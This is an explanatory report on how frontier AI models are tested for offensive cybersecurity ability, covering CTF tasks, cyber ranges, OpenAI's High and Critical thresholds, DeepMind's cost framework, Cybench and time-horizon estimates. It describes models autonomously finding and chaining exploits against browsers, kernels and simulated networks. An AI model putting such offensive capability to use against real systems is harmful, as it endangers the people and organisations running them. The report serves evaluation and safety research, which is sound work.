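# Isolated tasks and full attack scenarios: testing what frontier AI models can do in offensive cybersecurity

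## What isolated tasks and attack scenarios are

Offensive cybersecurity evaluations test how well an AI model can attack computer systems. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Specialist firms such as Irregular also build these tests. According to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, OpenAI and Anthropic use the firm's test suite to assess their models.

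Most of these tests take one of two forms. An isolated task, or atomic task, is a self-contained problem with one objective that mainly tests one skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) or web exploitation. In a scenario, the model must complete several dependent steps to reach an operational goal, such as copying protected data out of a company's network. Evaluators tend to report the two separately. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty and its separate set of simulated networks for multi-step attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also lists results for "Atomic Challenges" separately from those for scenarios.

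### The stages of an intrusion

Security professionals divide an intrusion into stages, and several catalogues of these exist. Two of the best known are Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. Five stages are enough to follow most test results:

- Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target and its systems.
- Initial access: the attacker gains a first foothold, such as a working account or control of one machine.
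- Privilege escalation: the attacker turns limited rights on a system into broader ones.
- Movement between machines (lateral movement): the attacker uses the first foothold to reach other systems.
- Reaching the goal: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as taking data or disrupting a service.

Real operations usually repeat some of these stages. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which presents a method for scoring the difficulty of scenarios, works through a ten-step exercise that MITRE assembled from the public record of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In that exercise, the attacker collects easily accessible data on the first machine, judges whether the victim is worth more effort, and only then secures lasting access. After moving to a second machine, the attacker collects data again. Staying unnoticed can make any of the five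 stages harder, so it is not listed as a separate stage, and Irregular scores it at each step.

A test may also leave out stages of an attack. AISI's simulated attacks start with the attacker already having access to the network, so completing one doesn't show whether a model could gain that access itself.

### How a model takes a test

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold first sends the model a description of the objective and the available tools. The model replies with a command, the scaffold runs it on a virtual machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. People call a model that works this way an agent.

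The loop ends when the agent reaches the objective, gives up or uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write in one attempt. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long attempts many scaffolds condense the earlier part of the record, a step known as context compaction. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes using a standard loop of reasoning and acting, common security tools, compaction and budgets of up to 100 million tokens for The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks.

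A score therefore reflects the model, the scaffold and the budget together. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved the results on the institute's hardest test to date.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

The usual form of an isolated task is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, which comes from competitions among human hackers. As Ghanem (2025) describes it in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the player connects to a vulnerable server that holds a hidden string, the flag, and must exploit the server's weaknesses to recover it. Scoring is simple because a program only has to compare the submitted string with the correct one. Hundreds of people have often already attempted the public challenges, which gives evaluators a human baseline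 at no cost. However, many of those people publish their solutions, which may then be in a model's training data.

A flag also gives a coarse score, because an agent that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that never found the server. Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by setting checkpoints or by reading the record of the agent's actions, and Ghanem recommends both.

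A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which evaluators run scenarios. A range can have several operating systems, firewalls between its parts, and information in one place that is useful only in another, while a typical CTF challenge consists of a few Linux containers that can all connect to one another. The agent may have to explore, abandon a dead end, and return to an earlier machine with something it has learned since. Ranges still simplify real networks. AISI noted that the ranges on which it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts.

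Evaluators can score a range by its final state, such as whether data left the network or a simulated industrial controller changed its behaviour. They can also award partial credit. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps in nine milestones, and its evaluators measure progress by the milestones the agent reaches. But a range can also use a secret string, or flag, as proof of success, and many use something close to one. The presence of a flag is therefore a poor guide to whether a test is an isolated task or a scenario.

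### Three levels of test

The division into tasks and scenarios is fairly coarse, since a chain of three steps and a simulated campaign against a whole company both count as scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a private set of scenarios, offers a finer scale with three levels. It uses an attack tree, a diagram of the routes an attacker could take to a goal and the conditions each step requires.

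| Level | What the model faces | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One atomic capability | Baseline skill, such as writing a piece of code | Sequencing and adaptation |
| Path | Several steps along one branch of an attack tree | Planning, decisions, and use of a long record of earlier steps | The rest of the operation |
| Campaign | A full simulated attack with several possible routes, friction and uncertainty | Competence across the whole operation, including recovery from errors | Some of the complexity, defensive behaviour and human factors of real systems |

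The gap in the table's last cell comes from Irregular's more general admission that no simulation fully reproduces a production network. The firm lists gaps in coverage for the other levels, but for the campaign level it lists practical drawbacks instead. Campaign tests are hard to design, and they lose their value if their contents leak into training data.

The path level is useful because it separates failures in carrying out a sequence of tasks from failures in choosing a route. According to Irregular, models commonly do well on individual tasks and then fail when they have to put the same tasks in order, choose between branches or repair the results of their own mistakes. Task-level tests cannot expose these failures because the evaluator prepares a clean state for each task, so an error in one never carries over into the next. At the path level errors do carry over, but the agent has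 only one branch to follow. In a campaign the agent must also choose a route, and it can fail by pursuing a plan that could not have worked, however well it executes each step.

### Dependence between steps and planted weaknesses

Tests can differ in whether their steps depend on one another and in whether the weakness is planted, meaning that the test's designers put it in the target on purpose and so know that a solution exists. People often conflate these two differences when they contrast simple tests with realistic ones. Either property can occur without the other, as four existing tests illustrate.

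| | Planted weakness | No planted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Cybench: public CTF challenges | FrontierCyber: fixed objectives on real devices and software |
| Chained | The Last Ones: a corporate network with a prepared 32-step attack | Zero Energy: a hardened company network with no prepared route |

An agent that fails to find a planted weakness has missed something that was certainly there, whereas one that fails against a real system may have missed a flaw or may have had no usable flaw within reach. Planting also gives evaluators a firm idea of how difficult the test is. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* says that the benchmark gives up this advantage, so its designers have to estimate the difficulty of each challenge beforehand and correct the estimate after seeing how models perform. In return, a success is better evidence that a model can discover flaws, because nobody planted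 a solution for it to find.

Some evidence suggests that whether a flaw was planted can matter a great deal, even without chaining. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a report by the consultancy Booz Allen in which every model scored near the ceiling against a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero against a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. The zero deserves caution because the same paragraph of the report credits Anthropic's frontier models with spotting the flaw and doesn't explain the contradiction. The Next Web advises reading the zero as applying to the scoring and not to every attempt. Even so, planted CTF challenges and an unplanted range differ in both the type of flaw and the length of the chain, so a reader comparing scores on the two cannot attribute the whole difference to chain length.

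Some tests don't fit neatly into one cell. FrontierCyber counts as isolated because each challenge sets one objective on one target system, but some of its phone challenges require a chain of several exploits. It also includes older versions of software whose flaws are already public. Nobody planted those flaws, but a model may have read about them, so Irregular marks these challenges separately. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the Zero Energy range has no deliberately planted route to compromise. However, a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

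### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Published results often describe a model as capable of "end-to-end" attacks, but the phrase has two different meanings. Some writers use it for work on a single target, in which the model finds a flaw, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and shows that the exploit works. Irregular similarly uses it for a chain of steps on one phone, from an incoming text message to access that survives a restart. Others use it for a whole operation across a network, as AISI does when it says that its ranges measure the ability to conduct end-to-end cyberattacks.

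The difference matters in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI treats a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model could in principle meet only one of these conditions, and a reader who takes "end-to-end" to mean finding and exploiting one flaw would confuse the two.

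In this report, "end-to-end" refers only to a whole operation, from the starting position that the test provides to the operational goal. Work on a single flaw is called "discovery and exploitation". Even so, how much of an attack "end-to-end" covers depends on the starting position, which in AISI's ranges already includes access to the network.

### Autonomous capability and uplift

Nearly all the tests described so far measure autonomous capability, which is what a model achieves without human help. Many people who read the results instead want to know about uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best tools available without it.

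Uplift is measured by comparing how well attackers do with and without a model's help. In an invented example, 3 of 20 novices complete an intrusion with ordinary tools, while 11 of 20 similar novices succeed with the model, an uplift in success rate of 40 percentage points. If 18 of 20 experts succeed without the model and 19 of 20 with it, the uplift is only 5 points, although the experts may also have finished much sooner with the model. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies the attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) calls for threat models to address attackers of varying capability, from novices to the organised groups known as advanced persistent threats. Irregular similarly distinguishes between enabling people who could not otherwise carry out an attack and accelerating people who could.

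A model's autonomous capability may not match the uplift it gives human attackers. A model that never completes a scenario by itself might still supply the one step an attacker lacks, while one that does might add little for a skilled team with good tools of its own. People working with a model can also get better results than the model gets alone. When AISI used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive and actionable findings.

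Irregular argues that the abilities a model needs for multi-step scenarios also allow it to guide a minimally skilled user through a complete attack. This is plausible, since a model that can run the whole operation leaves the user little to do, but it remains an inference unless a test includes users of that skill level and a comparison group working without the model. AISI made no such comparison in its tests on Zero Energy and, as Help Net Security points out, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

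## Decide what claim the test must support

A score on a hacking test matters only as evidence for some claim about the model. Different claims need different tests, so an evaluator should choose the claim first. Four common claims are listed below, in order from the least evidence needed to the most.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: the model can do one kind of work, such as reverse engineering | Isolated tasks | Whether it can combine that skill with others |
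| Autonomy: the model can carry an operation through alone | Scenarios in a cyber range | Whether it could do the same in a larger or better defended network |
| Uplift: the model helps a given kind of attacker | A comparison of such attackers with and without the model | How many of these attackers exist and what they would do |
| Expected harm: the model raises the damage that attacks cause | No single test; evaluators must combine uplift results with estimates about attackers, targets and defences | How good those estimates are |

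The later claims do not always include the earlier ones, since a model can provide uplift without autonomy.

In its simplest form, expected harm is the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the average damage of a success. Capability tests mostly help estimate the chance of success. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 5% succeed. If a model makes attempts so cheap that attackers make 300, expected harm triples even though the success rate is still 5%.

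The choice of test also depends on whether the evaluator wants to show that a model has an ability or that it lacks one. One verified success shows that the model can do something at least once, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so with that scaffold, budget and number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats test results as a lower bound for this reason. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability need to give the model the best conditions they can.

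### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do so by automating end-to-end operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations.
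- **Critical:** the model meets either of the two conditions described earlier. In short, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems on its own, or it can carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

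This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company still used the same two conditions for Critical when it assessed Astra in September.

Both cyber thresholds are mostly about autonomy, because they depend on what the model can automate or do without a human. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about uplift. It specifies both whom the model helps (a "novice" with a basic technical background) and the baseline (the tools available in 2021), so an evaluator knows which groups to compare, whereas the cyber thresholds specify neither.

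A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects to the emphasis on automation in OpenAI's High threshold, arguing that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The threshold's wording leaves some room for this case, since it presents automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. But OpenAI names no other way, and in its main tests the model works alone.

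### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI publishes its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) combines CTF challenges, a benchmark called CVE-Bench and a cyber range. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) keeps the first two but gives no results from OpenAI's own range.

| Test | What OpenAI wants to know | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
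|---|---|---|---|
| CTF challenges | Can the model solve professional-level security problems? | Saturated | 96.7% on a new, harder set |
| CVE-Bench | Can it consistently find and exploit real flaws in web applications? | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Cyber range | Can it conduct a whole operation in an emulated network? | 14 of 15 scenarios (93.33%) | No result given |

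The CTF challenges mainly test skill, although OpenAI requires each professional-level solution to chain at least two exploitation steps. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran every challenge 16 times and calculated how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts.

These challenges soon became too easy. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on an OpenAI CTF test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated OpenAI's professional-level set. OpenAI then picked 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved even with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, saturated those too.

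CVE-Bench takes its name from CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. OpenAI gave the model neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. The company wants to know whether the model succeeds consistently, so it reports an average success rate over three attempts. A consistent model costs less to run and may also escape defences that detect large numbers of repeated attempts. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems.

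Of the three tests, only the cyber range gives direct evidence of whether a model can carry out a whole operation autonomously. The model must plan how to reach an abstract goal, exploit the kinds of weaknesses attackers often find in real networks, and link those exploits together. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A pass requires only one success in 16 trials, so a model with a 10% chance of success in each trial would pass about 81% of the time. This bar is especially low in the scenario where the model has to evade security software, because a real defender would not reset the network after each trial. GPT-5.5 passed that scenario, but could have set off the defences in as many as 15 of the 16 trials.

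OpenAI did not take these strong results as evidence that GPT-5.5 had reached Critical. It attributed the model's range score to persistence, and noted that in other tests the model had shown limited ability to find and exploit new flaws. In one of these, an internal test called VulnLMP, the model spends days looking for unknown flaws in widely deployed, hardened software such as browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible leads but never produced a complete working exploit, mainly because it was poor at judging which leads deserved more work. GPT-5.6 Sol developed one flaw further than GPT-5.5 had, but also failed to produce a complete exploit.

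In OpenAI's view, a model can do well on the CTF challenges, CVE-Bench and the range without being able to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. This is reasonable, but the company's evidence covers only part of the Critical threshold. VulnLMP tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws, while the threshold's second condition concerns whole operations. A poor result on VulnLMP would show that a model doesn't meet that condition only if every novel operation required a new flaw. But OpenAI's framework also counts new methods of controlling compromised machines as novel operations, and VulnLMP isn't designed to test those.

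### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical threshold. By then, OpenAI had retired the CTF challenges and CVE-Bench as saturated and replaced VulnLMP with newer benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

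One of the new benchmarks, ExploitBench, asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine used in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model's recall of published flaws had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded only after recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it exploited two zero-days that it found during the test.

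The expert-led assessments match the wording of the threshold more closely. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working chain of exploits against a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra adapted the chain to that release in another 12 hours. In a separate assessment, it found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system kernel and gained full control from an unprivileged account within 12 hours.

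This is strong evidence of autonomous discovery and exploitation, which the first Critical condition covers. It is much weaker evidence for the second, since neither assessment required an operation across a defended network. A model needs to meet only one condition, so the rating doesn't establish that Astra meets both. Generalising from a browser and a kernel to "many" hardened critical systems also takes some judgement, particularly as Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of Astra.

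OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity, and that it helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Both results come from experts working with the model, so they don't show what it can do alone. Without a comparison group, they don't measure uplift either.

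A Critical rating also doesn't correspond to any particular benchmark score. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5% on ExploitGym, where a model must turn known flaws into working exploits. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which targets enterprise software.

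### Google DeepMind's cost framework

OpenAI's thresholds start from what a model can do without help. Google DeepMind has proposed starting from what an attack costs. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages of an attack cheap. A high score in reverse engineering does not by itself tell a defender what to do, they point out, whereas a fall in the cost of a particular stage suggests where to strengthen defences. Their method has four steps:

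1. Evaluators collect a "basket" of representative attacks, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The paper draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settles on seven types of attack, chosen for how common and severe they are and how much AI might help.
2. They divide each attack into stages and look for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers face the greatest difficulty. Cost here includes time, labour, specialist knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the stage against many targets.
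3. They build tests for those bottlenecks. A test can measure how often the model succeeds, or how quickly a person using the model finishes compared with someone using ordinary tools.
4. They combine the results into a score for the overall change in cost, and can give more weight to common or critical attacks.

For the third step, Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 new challenges with outside partners. Some involved one vulnerable system, some required the model to avoid detection, and others took place in a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that is now far behind the frontier, solved 8 of the 10 easiest challenges but only 4 of the other 40. Overall, 16% of its 1,270 attempts succeeded. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out end-to-end attacks nor significantly assist with high-impact ones.

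Its results varied a lot between skills. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the format, since the operational security tasks rarely required a long series of error-free commands.

These results are success rates for a model working alone, so they measure only indirectly how much effort the model saves an attacker. A model that succeeds 40% of the time could save an attacker most of the work if failed attempts use few resources and are easy to spot, or almost none if an expert has to check every attempt. To measure this directly, evaluators would need to time people doing the same work with and without the model.

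An example with invented numbers shows why the distribution of costs matters. An attack costs $100,000 without AI. Model A scores 95% on reconnaissance tests and cuts the cost of that stage by 90%. Model B scores only 40% on tests of initial access, but this is enough to halve the cost of that stage.

| Stage | Without AI | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $4,000 | $400 | $4,000 |
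| Initial access | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Privilege escalation | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Movement between machines | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Reaching the goal | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$96,400** | **$75,000** |

Model A scores higher but saves the attacker only 3.6% of the total cost, while Model B saves 25%. The overall saving from one stage is that stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the proportion of the stage's cost that the model removes. Reconnaissance makes up 4% of the total here, so even a perfect model could save no more than 4% overall by helping with it.

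The answer changes if the attack follows a different pattern. Suppose the attacker has to investigate 50 companies to find one worth attacking. Reconnaissance then costs $200,000 and the whole attack $296,000. Model A, with the same test score, would reduce the total to $116,000, a saving of about 61%. Evaluators therefore need to consider a range of attacks rather than a single typical one.

Average costs can also obscure the attackers for whom a model matters most, those who lack the knowledge to complete a stage and cannot hire anyone who has it. The dollar figures in the table do not measure that barrier.

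## Build and score the isolated tasks

Testing a claim about skill requires a suite of isolated tasks. The main choices are which skills to cover, how to grade difficulty, how much help to give the model, and whether to publish the tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, is a good example to study because its designers explained most of these choices in detail. They took 40 challenges from four CTF competitions and put them into a common format that any agent could attempt.

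### Choose the skills and check that each task works

Cybench covers six common categories of CTF challenge: cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics (working out what happened from files and records), exploitation and a miscellaneous group. AISI's narrow tasks test a similar range. Irregular divides its private suite, the Atomic Challenges, into network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion, which means avoiding detection by security tools. Cybench has no category for evasion. Models still fail at evasion about half the time in Irregular's tests, so a suite that omits it overstates the range of their attack skills.

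Each Cybench task has a description of the goal, some starter files and a program that checks the answer. In one task, the agent receives the source code of a login service with a dummy flag in it, while the real flag is only on a server running the service. The agent can find the flaws by reading the code, but it has to exploit them on the server to get the real flag.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for every task, which runs automatically to confirm that the task still builds and can be solved. Without this check, a broken task looks the same as a failure by the model. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters reports that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve. Grading can also be wrong. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic warned that its Cybench scores might not match earlier ones because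 it had found that its grading sometimes rejected correct answers.

### Grade the difficulty

Zhang and colleagues graded difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes and are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A wide spread keeps a suite useful for longer because weak models can solve some tasks and strong models still fail at others.

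First solve times are based on how quickly teams solved the tasks, whereas the points in many competitions reflect the organisers' guesses beforehand. First solve times also predicted the results of 2024 models well. Without hints, models had some success on 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes, and none on tasks with longer times. However, the fastest team's time understates how long a typical expert would need, and times from different competitions are hard to compare because different teams took part.

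AISI instead grades its tasks by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the breakdown for 70 of its 96 narrow tasks, the subset that it uses to compare new models with old ones:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity experience | 18 |
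| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Non-specialists can interpret these levels more easily than solve times, but the expert level has so few tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points.

### Decide how much help to give

Because a flag gives no credit for partial progress, Zhang and colleagues divided each task into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag. For the login service, the questions include which file contains the account credentials and which contains the flaw. This produces three different scores:

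- **Unguided:** whether the agent finds the flag without seeing the subtasks.
- **Subtask-guided:** whether it finds the flag after working through the subtasks.
- **Subtask:** the fraction of the subtasks that it answers correctly.

The choice of score can change which model looks best. On Cybench, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest subtask score, at 46.8%, but found only 10% of the flags unguided. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score, at 17.5%. A reader who saw only the 46.8% would greatly overestimate how often o1-preview could finish a task without guidance.

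Guidance raised GPT-4o's score from 12.5% to 17.5% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5% to 15%. These changes are small, at two tasks and one task out of 40, and each model had a single attempt. The guided and unguided runs also differed in more than the hints. Unguided agents had 15 steps for the whole task, while guided agents had five steps for each subtask and only one chance to answer it.

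Some tests build a hint into every task. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source software, the model receives a general description of the flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83% in Anthropic's tests, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those scores are evidence that a model can locate and trigger a flaw it has been told about, but weaker evidence that it would have known what to look for without the description.

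### Choose between public and private tasks

Public tasks let anyone check a result or test a new model. Peters, who paid for his experiments himself, says he could not have done his study without public benchmarks. But a model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training (contamination), in which case its score partly measures memory.

Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing challenges from 2022 to 2024, nearly half of them released after most of the tested models' training data ended. They cite an earlier study in which Claude 3 beat the median human score on a university competition's 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training cutoff. One would expect that drop if the model had relied on published solutions, though the 2023 challenges may also have been harder.

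Selecting recent tasks only delays contamination, because later models may be trained on them. Irregular keeps its tasks private. Experts write its Atomic Challenges (which the firm has also called Atomic Tasks) and avoid overlap with public challenges, and Irregular publishes only aggregate results. This makes memorisation much less likely, but outsiders have to trust the firm's account of what the tasks contain and how hard they are. An evaluator with enough resources can use both public and private tasks. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

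### How the tasks became too easy

Scores on both kinds of suite rose sharply in 2025. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and most of the improvement came in the second half of 2025. On the hard tier of Irregular's private suite, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn.

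| Suite | Starting point | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 10% (early 2024) | 82% | 100% on 35 of the 40 tasks (Mythos Preview, 10 attempts each) |
| Irregular's hard tier | Near zero (until mid-2025) | About 60% | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every medium and hard task at least once |

The private results make it hard to explain the rise by contamination alone, but they don't show how much the models themselves improved, because each point on Irregular's curve averages the best models of the time and the scaffolds changed as well. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. The Cybench figures have a similar weakness, since many come from developers' system cards and cover only a subset of the tasks. The 2026 figure for Irregular's suite is also the share of tasks solved at least once, a more generous measure than the average success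 rate used for the 2025 figure of 60%.

Many of Irregular's hard tasks require the model to chain several flaws or work out an undocumented protocol. They still count as isolated because each has a single objective.

By 2026, both suites were saturated or close to it, meaning the best models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, as saying that current tests cover only "the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities". He said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI hacking services, so it has an interest in that claim, but the claim fits the results from Anthropic and Irregular.

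### Calculate a time horizon

An average score depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the suite, so 60% on one suite may mean something quite different from 60% on another. The time horizon is an attempt to put results on a common scale. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and others have since applied it to hacking. It has four steps:

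1. Evaluators time human experts on each task, or estimate how long an expert would take.
2. They run the model on all the tasks and record its successes and failures.
3. They fit a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for each task length, falling from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
4. They find the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen probability, usually 50% or 80%.

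One way to write the curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the probability of success and t is the human time. Fitting the curve gives h, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve depends on the ratio of t to h, going from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours.

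Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths. The data here are invented.

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 16 | 80% | 81% |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 4 | 20% | 19% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The best fit has h = 64 minutes and b = 1.03, so the model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, t = h / 4^(1/b), or about 17 minutes. Because the same results give two horizons that differ by a factor of almost four, a published horizon means little without its probability. Both horizons refer to how long a human expert would take, not how long the model works, and the model may be much faster or slower.

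Evaluators can then plot the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and calculate how long the horizon takes to double.

The method needs some failures to estimate a model's horizon. If a newer model succeeded in all 100 attempts in this example, its success rate would not fall as the tasks got longer. A horizon of 100 hours would fit the data well, and one of 1,000 hours would fit slightly better. The evaluator could conclude only that the horizon was probably longer than the longest task.

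### AISI's estimates and the limit of its suite

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, reports that models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level narrow tasks in late 2023. Two years later the best models completed about half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. AISI estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling roughly every eight months, and treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time.

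In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 in a year instead of 2.8. The new estimate uses the 80% horizon and covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Using the 80% horizon probably didn't cause the change, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months for both the 50% and 80% horizons. The shorter period may explain some of it.

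AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute made the revised estimate. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. Each model had a simple scaffold and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Leaving out any one model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend does not depend on a single model. The estimated doubling time is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

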